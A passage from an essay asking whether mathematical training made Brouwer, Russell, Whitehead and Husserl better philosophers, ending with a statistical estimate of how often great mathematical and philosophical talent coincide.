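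Brouwer quarrelled easily. He once told the daughter of his friend and teacher Gerrit Mannoury that Mannoury "brought out the good in people, and I the bad". Having Brouwer removed did not win Hilbert the argument, so the end of the debate is poor evidence about who was right.

### What other people kept

Heyting did the most to make intuitionism usable. In 1930 he published a formal system for intuitionistic logic, but warned that no system of formulas could be equivalent to intuitionistic mathematics, because no fixed list of rules can exhaust the possibilities of thought. In the version of the system that Moschovakis and Vafeiadou present, strengthening a single axiom to allow the step from "not not *A*" to *A* gives classical logic.

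Once intuitionistic logic was a formal system, people could study and use it without sharing Brouwer's philosophy. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov suggested reading each formula as a problem and a proof as its solution. To solve "*A* or *B*" is to solve one of the two, and to solve "if *A* then *B*" is to have a method that turns any solution of *A* into a solution of *B*. A platonist can agree that this is a good logic of problem-solving and still believe that every statement is true or false. Van Atten (2016), in *Brouwer, L.E.J. (1881–1966)*, calls intuitionistic logic a by-product of intuitionism that came to have uses of its own.

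In 1967 the American mathematician Errett Bishop rebuilt a large part of analysis constructively. He left out choice sequences, so none of his theorems contradict ordinary mathematics. Computer scientists also use constructive logic to get programs from proofs. For example, a constructive proof that any two whole numbers have a greatest common divisor contains a method for finding it, which software can extract as a program. The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf developed a formal language in which proofs are programs, and proof software such as Rocq (formerly Coq) and Agda uses related languages. The software checks a proof much as a compiler checks a program. Users who don't need a program often add excluded middle as an axiom, so they evidently choose the logic for convenience rather than because they think Brouwer was right.

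The Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett did think that Brouwer might be right about logic, but for a different reason. In the 1970s he argued roughly as follows:

1. People learn what statements mean from how others use them, so a person who understands a statement must be able to show this in how he uses it.
2. On the classical view, understanding Goldbach's conjecture includes knowing what it would be for the conjecture to be true even if nobody could ever prove it.
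3. Nothing a person does could show that he knows this. He can only show that he would recognize a proof or a refutation.
4. So the meaning of a mathematical statement depends on what would count as a proof of it.
5. On that account of meaning, we have no right to assume that every statement is true or false.

Dummett's argument starts from public language, which Brouwer thought inessential to mathematics, and makes no reference to time or private mental constructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Dummett closer to Wittgenstein than to Brouwer. Starting from public language avoids an obvious difficulty in Brouwer's view. If mathematics is a wordless activity in each person's mind, it is hard to see how Brouwer could know that anyone else had carried out the same construction.

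Many philosophers reject step 3. We know what it is for one even number to be the sum of two primes, and we know what "every" means, so we seem to understand the whole conjecture by understanding its parts. Dummett could answer that we learned "every" from collections we could check, which is Brouwer's complaint about finite and infinite collections. Dummett did not convert most philosophers either, but they could not dismiss his argument as one man's mysticism, and they have debated it ever since.

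### Did mathematics make him a better philosopher?

Brouwer's success is very uneven across the four measures. Few specialists accepted his reasons, but his influence has lasted more than a century, and his logic is one of the most useful tools that any philosophy of mathematics has produced. His supporters and critics still dispute whether he was right because they disagree about what it means for a mathematical statement to be true.

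Brouwer's mathematical ability clearly helped. A philosopher without that ability could have objected to excluded middle, but could not have worked out which theorems fail without it or invented a new theory of real numbers to replace them. He was also good at one kind of philosophy. He noticed that "or" and "not" can have a stronger meaning than logicians had assumed, and he corrected his own earlier reading, though no theorem forced him to do either.

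The 1905 book is evidence against a shared talent. When Brouwer wrote about society, language and the self without the discipline of mathematics, he wrote with great confidence and almost no argument. Many people found his logic attractive only after later writers had separated it from his philosophy of mind, which Korteweg had told him was possible. If finding a new idea and finding convincing reasons for it took the same ability, we would expect Brouwer to have done both. But the later writers who gave better reasons also had mathematical talent, since Heyting was a mathematician and Dummett proved theorems in logic.

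Boghossian and Lindsay expect mathematics to teach the habit of following arguments, and Brouwer certainly had it. He followed his own further than almost anyone and gave up his best-known theorem in its original form. Most of his readers thought he should have given up an assumption instead. Both sides had learned from their mathematical training that they had to choose, but not which choice was better.

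Brouwer asked mathematicians to abandon theorems they used every week, whereas Frege and Turing offered new tools without asking anyone to give up anything they needed. Mathematicians would probably have resisted Brouwer even if he had argued as well as Dummett, so it is harder to judge his ability from their reaction.

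## Russell, Whitehead and Husserl: philosophy after leaving mathematics

Brouwer's best philosophy was about mathematics, so his philosophical talent is hard to separate from his mathematical talent. Bertrand Russell, Alfred North Whitehead and Edmund Husserl are a better test. All three took degrees in mathematics and later did their main philosophical work on matter, mind, value or experience, where theorems seldom help and where their views contradict one another.

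### Russell's break with idealism

Russell went to Trinity College, Cambridge, in 1890 to prepare for the Mathematical Tripos, an examination that ranked its candidates. He got a first in 1893, but later complained that his teachers had presented mathematics as a set of tricks for collecting marks. He sold his mathematics books and took the philosophy examination in 1894.

Most of his philosophy teachers were idealists, who held that reality is mental and that separate things are really aspects of a single whole. Russell agreed until 1898. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bertrand Russell*, he changed his mind over the idealist doctrine that a relation between two things always comes down to properties of those things, or of the whole they form. He argued that this fails for relations that run in only one direction:

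1. Suppose that event A is earlier than event B. Then B is not earlier than A.
2. We could try to replace this relation with a property of each event, for example that A happened in 1066 and B in 1815. But this works only because 1066 is earlier than 1815, which is the same relation again.
3. We could instead look for a property of the whole that A and B form. But A and B form the same whole whichever came first, so this can't distinguish "A is earlier than B" from "B is earlier than A".
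4. So some relations do not reduce to properties.

Mathematicians need such relations, since "less than" is one of them. Russell's mathematics therefore gave him a good reason to leave idealism, but a philosopher could reject it without a background in mathematics. His friend G. E. Moore, who had come to philosophy from classics, rejected idealism at the same time, and Russell said Moore had led the way.

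### *Principia Mathematica*

Russell returned to mathematics to defend logicism. He had discovered the paradox that wrecked Frege's system, and he and Whitehead, who had taught him at Trinity, set out to derive mathematics from logic without the paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Principia Mathematica* (1996), they expected to need a year and took almost ten. Russell did most of the philosophical work, Whitehead invented most of the notation, and they drafted every part three times. The three volumes appeared between 1910 and 1913. Cambridge University Press expected to lose £600 on them, and Russell and Whitehead each had to contribute £50.

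Russell and Whitehead avoided the paradox by sorting objects into types. Individuals come first, then classes of individuals, then classes of those classes, and so on. A class can have members only from the type below it, so it is meaningless to say that a class is a member of itself. They also restricted definitions that refer to a collection containing the thing being defined. This ruled out much of ordinary mathematics, so they added an axiom of reducibility, which restored most of it. Many critics thought Russell and Whitehead had no justification for the axiom except that they needed it.

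They had a similar problem with numbers, which they defined as classes of collections of the same size. If the universe contained only nine individuals, no collection of individuals would have ten or eleven members, so 10 and 11 would both be the empty class and therefore equal. Whitehead and Russell therefore assumed that there are infinitely many individuals, which looks more like a claim about the universe than a law of logic. Russell's former student Ludwig Wittgenstein was among those who denied that these axioms were logical truths.

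Whitehead and Russell replied that people accept an axiom largely because of what follows from it, and that self-evidence is only part of the reason. This is an odd defence of logicism, which was supposed to make arithmetic more certain, but it has lasted better as a view of axioms. Gödel (1944) wrote in *Russell's mathematical logic* that later developments had largely justified Russell's comparison of axioms with laws of nature, and he defended new axioms of set theory in the same way.

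Gödel was much harsher about the book's precision. He called it "a considerable step backwards as compared with Frege", mainly because it never states exactly which strings of symbols count as formulas. For example, it introduces phrases such as "the author of" through rules for translating any sentence containing them into one without them. Proving that every such sentence has exactly one translation requires a survey of all possible sentences. Frege had complained in 1912 that he could never tell whether Russell was talking about a sign or its meaning.

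This matters for Gödel's theorems because their proof assigns a number to every formula of a system, which requires knowing what the formulas are. He named *Principia* in the title of his 1931 paper but proved his result for a tidier system based on it. *Russell and Gödel* finds that *Principia* strongly influenced his work, although after reading part of it he had written to a friend that he was less enthusiastic than its reputation had led him to expect. Logicians relied on the book for about forty years while correcting it. They valued it for showing how much mathematics could be derived from so few assumptions, and they could supply the missing precision themselves.

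### The present King of France

Russell's most admired piece of philosophy is about the word "the". Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, asked how a phrase like "the present King of France" can contribute to the meaning of a sentence when France has no king. Two years earlier he had thought that every such phrase stands for something, which gives even golden mountains some kind of being. He now held that these phrases stand for nothing by themselves, and that one has to analyse the whole sentence. "The present King of France is bald" then makes three claims:

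1. There is at least one present King of France.
2. There is at most one.
3. Whoever is a present King of France is bald.

In the notation descended from Frege's, with *K* for "is a present King of France" and *B* for "is bald", this becomes

∃*x* (*K*(*x*) & ∀*y* (*K*(*y*) → *y* = *x*) & *B*(*x*))

France is a republic, so the first claim is false, and so is the sentence.

It seems to follow that "The present King of France is not bald" is true. But if we list all the bald things and all the things that are not bald, he is on neither list. Russell argued that the sentence is ambiguous. It can mean that there is exactly one present King of France and that he is not bald, which is false. It can also mean that it is not the case that there is exactly one present King of France and that he is bald, which is true. The two readings differ only in where "not" comes, much as the two readings of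 "Every boy loves some girl" differ in the order of "every" and "some".

The same analysis works for other puzzles. "The golden mountain does not exist" seems to refer to a thing while denying that it exists. On Russell's account, it means only that no single thing is both golden and a mountain. King George IV wanted to know whether Walter Scott was the author of the novel *Waverley*, but he presumably did not want to know whether Scott was Scott. Frege would have explained this by giving "Scott" and "the author of *Waverley*" different senses. Russell didn't need senses here, because he did not treat "the author of *Waverley*" as a name. On his analysis, the king wanted to know whether exactly one person wrote *Waverley* and whether that person was Scott.

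Gödel suspected that Russell had evaded a deeper problem. Suppose that "the author of *Waverley*" stands for Scott, and that what a sentence stands for depends only on what its parts stand for. Then "Scott is the author of *Waverley*" stands for the same thing as "Scott is Scott". With a few more assumptions, one can show that all true sentences stand for the same thing. Frege had accepted this conclusion and called that thing "the True". Russell avoided it by denying that "the author of *Waverley*" stands for Scott, but Gödel felt that something behind the puzzle was not yet completely understood.

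The best-known objection came from the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson, who held in *On Referring* (1950) that people use "the King of France" to pick someone out and then say something about him. A speaker in the reign of Louis XIV could use the sentence "The King of France is wise" to say something true or false. Someone who uses it today fails to pick anyone out, so the question of whether it is true or false does not arise. Russell thought the sentence asserts that there is a king, but on Strawson's view it only presupposes this.

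Strawson's account fits the way most people would react to the sentence, since they would be more likely to answer "But France has no king" than "That's false". It works less well for other examples, such as "The King of France is sitting in that chair", which PhilPapers' *Presuppositional Account of Descriptions* mentions. If the chair is empty, most people would probably just call this false.

Russell replied in 1957 that Strawson had confused the problem of the word "present", whose reference changes with the date, with the puzzle about the missing king, which remains if one writes "the King of France in 1905" instead. He said that the choice between calling the sentence "false" and calling it "neither true nor false" was purely verbal. Tensmeyer, in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, agrees that Russell's use of "false" is not essential to his theory. This defence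 is good if Russell was designing a clear language for logic and science, which was mostly what he wanted. It is weaker if he was describing English, because linguists want to know why speakers find some of these sentences false and others merely odd. Philosophers and linguists still disagree about how well the theory fits English, but Russell's formula has been a very successful tool, since even the theory's critics use it to state their disagreements.

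### Russell's changes of mind

Russell tried to apply the same method to the rest of philosophy. His rule was to replace things we only infer with logical constructions from things we know directly. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) he treated a table as a physical object that we infer from the colours and textures we experience. Two years later he defined the table as the series of its appearances, including those it would present from places where nobody is standing. From 1919 he held that minds and physical objects consist of the same neutral events in different arrangements. He compared this to a postal directory that lists every name twice, once alphabetically and once by address.

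Russell also gave up theories in response to criticism. In 1913 he was writing a book that treated judging that 5 + 7 = 12 as a relation between a person and five separate items: 5, plus, 7, equals and 12. Wittgenstein objected that a correct theory must make it impossible to judge nonsense. Russell's did not, because a person could stand in the same relation to "plus", "equals" and "7" in a meaningless order. Russell abandoned the manuscript. He had stated his theory, as Frege had stated Basic Law V, exactly enough for a critic to show what was wrong with it.

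Russell changed his mind even more often in ethics. In the 1890s he tried three definitions of "good" in terms of desire, the last being "what we desire to desire". Moore then argued that no such definition could work because goodness is a property of its own, and Russell accepted this until 1913. In 1922 he briefly thought that all judgements of good and bad were false. For most of his later life he held that they are neither true nor false, because "X is good" only expresses the wish that everyone desired X. He was never comfortable with this view. He could not refute the arguments for it, but he also could not believe that wanton cruelty was wrong only because he disliked it.

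Critics have been fairly hard on this record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* praises some of his ideas as original and ahead of their time, but says he abandoned good theories for worse ones because of weak objections. It adds that his later ethics is open to objections he had raised himself when younger. *Russell's Humean Wobble*, the encyclopedia's supplement on his last book about ethical theory, calls the book's theory "a bit of a mess".

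Griffin (1998), in *Russell, Bertrand Arthur William (1872–1970)*, gives a more charitable account. He argues that Russell always used the same method, which was to construct what science requires from the evidence and as few further assumptions as possible. On this account, Russell's changes of view are less abrupt than they look. The account fits his work on matter and mind well, because there he kept asking the same question and revised what he counted as evidence. It seems less helpful for ethics, since no science determines which moral claims a theory has to preserve.

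Russell's theory of meaning may even have led him astray in ethics. He held that we can understand a sentence only if we are acquainted with what its words mean. Charles Pigden argues that this principle led him toward treating moral judgements as expressions of desire. If there is no property of goodness, nobody can be acquainted with it, so "good" can't get its meaning by standing for that property. Yet we do understand the word, so it must do something other than describe. The argument is neat, but Russell himself could hardly believe its conclusion. He said he remained perplexed, whereas a mathematician in that position would probably have rechecked the premises.

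### Whitehead's world of events

Whitehead (1861–1947) worked as a mathematician for much longer than Russell. He taught at Trinity for twenty-five years, and the Royal Society elected him for his work on algebra and the foundations of mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred North Whitehead* reports that when he became a professor of philosophy at Harvard in 1924, people joked that the first philosophy lectures he attended were his own.

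Whitehead reached philosophy through geometry and physics. He was supposed to write a fourth volume of *Principia*, on geometry, and wanted to define a point without assuming that anyone can perceive something with no size, so he started with regions of space that do have size. A series of regions, each inside the last and shrinking without limit, closes in on a point, and Whitehead defined the point as the class of all the series that close in on the same place. He later did the same with events, which have both size and duration, to define points of space and time. Russell admired this method and used it as a model for his own constructions.

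Whitehead proposed a rival to Einstein's theory of gravitation in 1922. He objected to Einstein's view that matter curves space-time, because he thought that measurement makes sense only if space and time are uniform. His theory gave the same predictions as Einstein's for the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight by the sun, and for decades no experiment could distinguish the two. Their predictions differ slightly for a pair of stars orbiting each other, and in 2008 physicists used measurements of such a pair to show that Einstein's were right.

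*Process and Reality* (1929), Whitehead's main work of metaphysics, offers no comparable test. Its central claim is that the world consists of events. Most earlier philosophers had thought it consists of substances, things like stones or atoms that stay the same while their properties change. For Whitehead, a stone is a long succession of tiny events, each repeating roughly the same pattern, as a wave keeps its shape while the water in it changes.

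One of Whitehead's arguments comes from the mathematics of motion. Physicists describe a particle as having a position and a velocity at each instant. But a single instant contains no change of position, so mathematicians define the velocity at an instant by looking at shorter and shorter intervals around it. Whitehead concluded that stretches of time are basic and that instants are abstractions from them. He also argued that an electric charge affects the field around it at every distance, so it isn't simply located in one place. He called it a "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" to treat the particle at an instant as the basic reality.

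These are reasonable objections to a world made of frozen instants. They are less effective against substances, since someone can agree that velocity requires a stretch of time and still believe that a lasting particle moves during it. Whitehead's positive theory goes much further than the arguments. He held that each basic event is a momentary experience that takes in the events before it and partly decides what to make of them. He thought this was true of the events in a stone as well as those in a brain, although he did not think that stones are conscious. He also held that God gives each event an aim but can't force it to comply, and preserves every event after it has passed.

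Theologians had good reason to be interested in Whitehead's idea of God. Christians who believe an all-powerful God created everything from nothing have to explain why he allows suffering. Whitehead's God persuades rather than controls, so he is not responsible for everything that happens, and he shares in the suffering as "the fellow-sufferer who understands". The philosopher Charles Hartshorne developed these ideas into a fuller account of God, and process theology became a separate movement. Reeves and Brown's *The Development of Process Theology* describes a wide influence on British and American theologians, who in some cases revised Whitehead's metaphysics closely and in others borrowed from it imprecisely.

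Few analytic philosophers followed Whitehead. When the book appeared, the Vienna Circle and its allies were arguing that metaphysics was meaningless, and many philosophers who later rejected that argument still discussed one problem at a time. Whitehead offered a whole system in his own vocabulary, and it is hard to accept or refute any part of it without learning the rest. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred North Whitehead (1861—1947)*, people often call him one of the "most-quoted but least-read" philosophers. His claim that stones consist of experiences also put people off, and he gave no proof of it. He thought philosophers had been wrong to copy the deductive method of mathematics, and should instead take ideas that work in one area, generalize them, and see whether they make sense of everything else. This gives readers little reason to accept his system unless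 they find it illuminating.

### Husserl, Frege and the origin of number

Husserl (1859–1938) had the most rigorous mathematical training of the three. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl (1859—1938)* reports that he was remembered at school as a mediocre student who loved mathematics. In Berlin he studied under Weierstrass and Kronecker, who were exacting about definitions and proofs. He took his doctorate in Vienna with a thesis on the calculus of variations, the study of finding the best curve for a purpose, such as the slope down which a ball rolls fastest between two points. Bell, in *Prolegomenon*, finds little sign of a serious interest in philosophy before then. Husserl became Weierstrass's assistant in 1883, and his wife recalled that he felt "totally a mathematician" then.

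A year later he was back in Vienna, attending the philosopher Franz Brentano's lectures. Brentano taught that every mental act is directed at something, so we always see something or fear something. He thought philosophers should begin by describing such acts carefully. Husserl applied this to his old subject in *Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1891). He argued that we get the idea of number by attending to several things together and ignoring what they are like, so that each counts only as "something". Three is then something and something and something. We can do this directly only for small collections, and have to use symbols for larger numbers.

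Husserl also criticized Frege. Pairing off knives and plates shows that there are equally many of each, but Husserl thought it does not show what their number is. This was a fair point, and Frege had worried about something similar, which is why he went on to identify numbers with extensions.

Frege replied in a scathing review in 1894. Suppose that a black cat and a white cat are sitting side by side, and we stop attending to their colour, posture and places. If we ignore every difference between them, nothing is left to make them two, but if we keep some difference, they are not the bare "somethings" that Husserl needed. Frege's broader complaint was that Husserl had confused numbers with ideas in people's minds. Ideas are private, so each person would have their own number two, and arithmetic would become a branch of psychology.

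The argument about the cats is strong. The broader complaint is less fair, since Husserl had tried to distinguish the act of counting from what we count, though not always clearly. In any case, the first volume of his *Logical Investigations* (1900) famously attacks the view that logic rests on psychology. He argued that psychological laws are vague, only probable and learned from experience, whereas nobody thinks it merely probable that a statement and its denial can't both be true. He also withdrew his main criticisms of Frege.

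Scholars disagree about whether Frege changed Husserl's mind, and Zahavi (2025) sets out the dispute in *Notes to Edmund Husserl*. Dagfinn Føllesdal argued in 1958 that Frege's review did change it. J. N. Mohanty and others have since given more weight to Husserl's own reading of Bolzano and of the philosopher Hermann Lotze. Mohanty's best evidence is a review that Husserl published in 1891, which already separates the meaning of an expression from the ideas that accompany it. If Mohanty is right, Husserl was moving away from his early view three years before Frege attacked it, and the attack can at most have sped up the change. Bolzano was also a mathematician, so another mathematician may have influenced Husserl even if Frege did not.

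### Phenomenology

Husserl kept Brentano's starting point and used it to build phenomenology. A phenomenologist sets aside the question of whether things exist and describes how they appear. When I look at a die I see at most three of its faces, yet I experience a solid object with other faces that I would see if I turned it over. A melody seems to be one thing although I hear only one moment of it at a time. Husserl thought such descriptions, if careful enough, would give every science a firm foundation.

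Husserl looked for what is essential to a thing by varying it in imagination. I can imagine a red patch turning blue, shrinking or becoming round, but I can't imagine it losing all its extent and still being a coloured patch, so colour must be extended. This resembles a topologist's search for properties that survive stretching, and Husserl probably owed some of it to his mathematical training. But a topologist can prove that a property survives, while Husserl could only report that he had tried and failed to imagine the opposite. If two people report different results, the method gives them no further way to check who is right.

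Husserl wanted philosophy to be as rigorous as a science, and few of his successors shared that hope. His assistant Martin Heidegger turned phenomenology into an inquiry about existence, and Jean-Paul Sartre and Maurice Merleau-Ponty used it to write about freedom and the body. Gödel was unusual in hoping to use phenomenology to find new axioms. Through Heidegger and the French philosophers, Husserl influenced most of continental philosophy, whose practitioners have a reputation for caring little about logic.

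### How far the training explains the philosophy

Whitehead and Russell took the same Cambridge examination about ten years apart and then worked on the same book for almost a decade. Afterwards they disagreed about nearly everything in metaphysics. Russell thought we can learn nothing about what an event B is like in itself from the fact that another event, A, came before it. Whitehead thought B is partly made out of A and would have been a different event without it. Husserl would have asked them how A and B appear to anyone as earlier and later. So a mathematical education did not determine their conclusions, even about order in time, a subject close to mathematics.

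People without a mathematical education also held many of the same views. Moore rejected idealism along with Russell. William James, who had trained in medicine, strongly influenced Russell's view that mind and matter consist of the same stuff and Whitehead's idea that experience comes in drops. Husserl learned from Brentano that mental acts have objects.

Their mathematical training is easier to see in how they worked. Russell and Whitehead both defined doubtful things, such as points and tables, as constructions from less doubtful ones, just as mathematicians of their time constructed real numbers from fractions. This technique let them state exactly what they were assuming. Philosophers without that training could also learn it, and many in the next generation did, since logic was by then part of a philosopher's education. But Russell and Whitehead could not use the technique to decide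 what to start from. Russell started from colours and sounds and Whitehead from events, and neither could prove to the other that his choice was better.

Russell's best-received philosophy is certainly the part nearest to logic. Which part of Whitehead's work is best received depends on the reader. Logicians know him for *Principia* and for geometry without points, while theologians need neither and read *Process and Reality*. Husserl is the clearest exception, because his book on arithmetic has far fewer readers than his phenomenology. The part nearest to logic seems to do best among philosophers who already value logic, who are also the most likely to call Russell the best philosopher of the three.

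Whitehead was probably the strongest mathematician of the three, at least outside logic, and he persuaded the fewest philosophers.

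## Other cases and what a list of famous names can show

Frege, Gödel, Brouwer and Russell were all trained in mathematics, so comparing them can't show how they would have done in philosophy without that training. For that we also need philosophers who were poor at mathematics, and great mathematicians whose philosophy convinced hardly anyone.

| | Philosophy that many specialists accepted or used | Philosophy that persuaded few |
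|---|---|---|
| Strong mathematics | Leibniz, Ramsey, Kripke, Putnam | Cantor, Grothendieck |
| Weak mathematics | Hobbes, Wittgenstein | Almost everyone else |

"Weak" here means weak compared with the other people in the table. The last cell contains most of humanity. Lists of famous names leave these people out, although a correlation depends on them as much as on anyone else.

### Strong in both

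Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz invented calculus independently of Newton and published it first, in 1684. His theory that the world consists of mind-like units called monads has few supporters now, but philosophers constantly use his idea of possible worlds, which he introduced as the alternatives God considered before creating this one.

Frank Ramsey died in 1930, aged twenty-six. One of his theorems started a branch of combinatorics. The theorem's best-known case is that any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another. In a 1926 philosophy paper, he showed how to measure the strength of a person's beliefs by the bets they would accept, and economists and philosophers still build on this work.

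Saul Kripke was eighteen when he published a completeness theorem for modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. In lectures in 1970, he argued against Frege and Russell that a name does not stand for whoever fits some description. He also argued that water is necessarily H₂O, even though chemists had to discover this. Many philosophers changed their minds on both points.

Hilary Putnam worked with Martin Davis and Julia Robinson on Hilbert's question of whether an algorithm can determine which whole-number equations have solutions. In 1961 they published most of the proof that no algorithm can, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed it in 1970. In philosophy, Putnam proposed that a mental state such as pain is whatever plays a certain role in a creature's thought and behaviour, no matter what the creature is made of. This became one of the leading theories of mind, though Putnam later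 rejected it.

### Hobbes and Wittgenstein

Thomas Hobbes was about forty when he first read Euclid. In 1655, four years after *Leviathan*, he published a method for squaring the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only ruler and compasses. John Wallis, the professor of geometry at Oxford, exposed the mistakes. Hobbes spent more than twenty years defending and revising his attempts, and eventually attacked accepted parts of geometry rather than concede. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that the construction is impossible. Political philosophers still teach and argue about *Leviathan*.

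Ludwig Wittgenstein studied engineering before he went to Cambridge to work with Russell, and he proved no major theorem. In notes published after his death, he discussed a sentence that asserts its own unprovability and seemed to treat "true" as if it meant "provable in Russell's system". Gödel wrote in 1972 that Wittgenstein had not understood his incompleteness theorem, or had pretended not to. Juliet Floyd and Putnam argued in 2000 that the notes contain a good point: if someone refuted the sentence in a consistent system, the system's "numbers" could not all be ordinary numbers, and we would have reason to stop reading the sentence as a statement about proofs.

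Hobbes and Wittgenstein are the best evidence in the table that a person can do major philosophy without mathematical ability. Hobbes's mistakes were plain and he kept making them, but he started mathematics very late, and nobody knows how he would have done with Wallis's education. He admired geometry and tried to argue the same way in his political philosophy, from definitions to consequences. He seems to have learned the style of a proof without learning to recognize when one had failed. Wittgenstein's remarks are weaker evidence, since specialists still dispute whether they contain a mistake.

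### Cantor and Grothendieck

Georg Cantor founded the theory of infinite sets and believed that God had revealed it to him. He assured Catholic theologians that his infinite numbers were part of creation, and that God alone was absolutely infinite. Cardinal Johannes Franzelin accepted this distinction in 1886, but he rejected Cantor's further argument that God's perfection required him to create an actual infinity, objecting that this would take away God's freedom. Mathematicians who adopted Cantor's set theory mostly ignored the theology he attached to it.

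Alexander Grothendieck rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s and won a Fields Medal. He gave up his career around 1970. In *La Clef des songes* ("The Key to Dreams"), which he wrote in the 1980s, he argued that dreams come from God. Few philosophers have read it, so they have ignored his philosophy more than they have rejected it.

Each combination of talents therefore occurs, which is enough to refute some claims. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton answered the view that mathematicians are necessarily one-sided by naming several who were not, and he called Leibniz "universally gifted". One such person would have been enough. Similarly, Hobbes alone refutes the claim that nobody can be a great philosopher without being good at mathematics. But we can't tell from a few hand-picked people how common each combination is.

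### Counts of double eminence

A proper count of people eminent in both mathematics and philosophy is hard to find. Psychologists have studied how common versatility is in general, and *Versatility in Genius* (Simonton, 2021) reviews their work. In the most relevant sample, Vincent Cassandro (1998) classified 2,102 creators with entries in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He found that 61% had achieved something in one area only, 15% in more than one area of the same field, and 24% in more than one field.

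About a quarter of Cassandro's creators were eminent in two or more fields, which makes a mathematician-philosopher seem less unusual. But Cassandro used seven broad fields, such as science, philosophy and literature, and the published breakdown does not separate mathematicians who were also philosophers from painters who were also poets. The creators were also all born by 1800, so most worked before the professions separated, and the figure can't show whether the overlap continued afterwards.

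It is also unclear whether the greatest people are the most versatile. Simonton reports that among 2,259 scientists, eminence correlated at 0.24 with the number of fields to which they contributed significantly. The most eminent tended to be either specialists or extremely diversified, like Descartes and Newton, so the relation was not linear. In Simonton's own 1976 study of 301 geniuses, versatility was associated with eminence among the political and military leaders but hardly at all among the creators.

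Biographies are also an awkward source for this question because biographers seldom record what a great man was bad at. Hobbes's poor geometry is well documented only because he published it. In *The Versatility of Genius*, White (1931) estimated the abilities of 300 eminent men in fields other than their own, on a scale where 0 was an average college student. Positive scores were far more common than negative ones, which may reflect real versatility, gaps in the biographies, or both.

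*Interdisciplinary Creativity Over Historical Time* (Simonton, 1975) compared 130 generations of European history and found that achievement in science and in philosophy tended to rise and fall together. This could happen even if nobody worked in both fields, for example if peace and wealth helped both scientists and philosophers.

One can at least look up what recent philosophers studied. Schwitzgebel's *The 253 Most Cited Works in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the five philosophers born since 1900 whom the encyclopedia cites most: David Lewis, W. V. O. Quine, Putnam, John Rawls and Kripke. Quine, Putnam and Kripke studied mathematics as undergraduates, according to *Well-known philosophers who did not start out with philosophy* (2008), an informal blog list compiled mostly from Wikipedia.

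Whether three out of five is a lot depends on how many philosophers in general studied mathematics. If one in ten did, three or more out of five would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. If three in ten did, it would happen about 16% of the time, which is unremarkable. The blog list doesn't show the proportion for philosophers in general. Of the 34 people on it, 22 studied mathematics, but it leaves out everyone who studied only philosophy. It also omits philosophers who combined philosophy with law, economics or classics, while including eleven who combined it with mathematics.

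Leiter (2016), in *So what did Anglophone philosophy faculty and students almost study instead?*, polled readers of his philosophy blog and got nearly 800 answers. English or another literature came first with 14%, then law with 12%, mathematics with 10%, and history and physics with 8% each. The respondents were volunteers, and almost studying a subject doesn't show talent for it. Leiter had the impression that the natural sciences, in which he included mathematics, would do better in the highest-ranked departments. Greenberg (2010) reports the philosopher Thomas Nagel's impression that many professional philosophers were first interested in mathematics or theoretical physics. Greenberg adds that he wasn't especially good at mathematics at school himself and sees no necessary connection. Mathematics and physics together were the choice of 18% in Leiter's poll, which makes Nagel's "many"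 reasonable, though it is well short of a majority.

The mathematicians stand out less over a longer period. Hicks (2013), in *The history of philosophy as a social network*, ranked philosophers by combining three measures of their place in a network of influence, including how many others they directly influenced. Descartes, who tied for fourth, and Leibniz, who tied for sixth, were major mathematicians, but Kant, Hegel, Marx, Aristotle, Plato, Nietzsche and Heidegger were not, and they all ranked at least as high as Leibniz.

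### How often extreme talents coincide

Since nobody has done the count, it helps to calculate what we should expect. Suppose talent for mathematics and talent for philosophy both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a correlation of *r* between them. Consider a mathematician who is 4 standard deviations above average, a level about one person in 32,000 reaches. How likely is she to be as far above average in philosophy?

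In this model, the average philosophical talent of people like her is *r* × 4, and individuals vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). For *r* = 0.6:

average = 0.6 × 4 = 2.4

spread = √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8

distance still to go = (4 − 2.4) / 0.8 = 2

She would therefore have to be 2 standard deviations better at philosophy than is usual for people with her mathematical talent. The chance of that is 2.3%. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

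| Correlation *r* | Average talent for philosophy | Spread | Chance of reaching 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.17% |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.44 | 18% |

The top row also gives the chance for a random member of the population. At *r* = 0.6, a great mathematician is about 700 times as likely as a random person to be an equally great philosopher, but the chance is still only 2%. Even at *r* = 0.9, a higher correlation than psychologists usually find between different abilities, more than four in five great mathematicians are not equally great philosophers.

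In a population of a billion, about 32,000 people would be at least 4 standard deviations above average in mathematics. If the two talents were unrelated, we would expect only one of these people to be as good at philosophy. At *r* = 0.6 we would expect about 1,100, or 3.6%. (This is higher than 2.3% because some of the 32,000 are well beyond the threshold.) The other 30,000 or so would reach that level only in mathematics. The same correlation would therefore supply enough names to fill a book arguing that the talents are the same and many more books arguing that they are separate, so we can't learn much about its size from Leibniz or Grothendieck.

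The typical great mathematician in this model is 2.4 standard deviations above average at philosophy, which makes her better than about 99% of people. But professional philosophers are also above average, and they might well find her work competent but unremarkable.

Cassandro's 24% is much higher than anything in the table except perhaps the last row. His standard was also much lower, since a creator needed only an encyclopaedia entry and an achievement in any second field to count. His figure does not establish a correlation.

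### Whether the best come together

Some people have the impression that the best mathematicians and philosophers tend to have both talents. Great mathematicians often have something to say about philosophy, which ordinary ones seldom do, and the philosophers who changed their field often knew a lot of mathematics.

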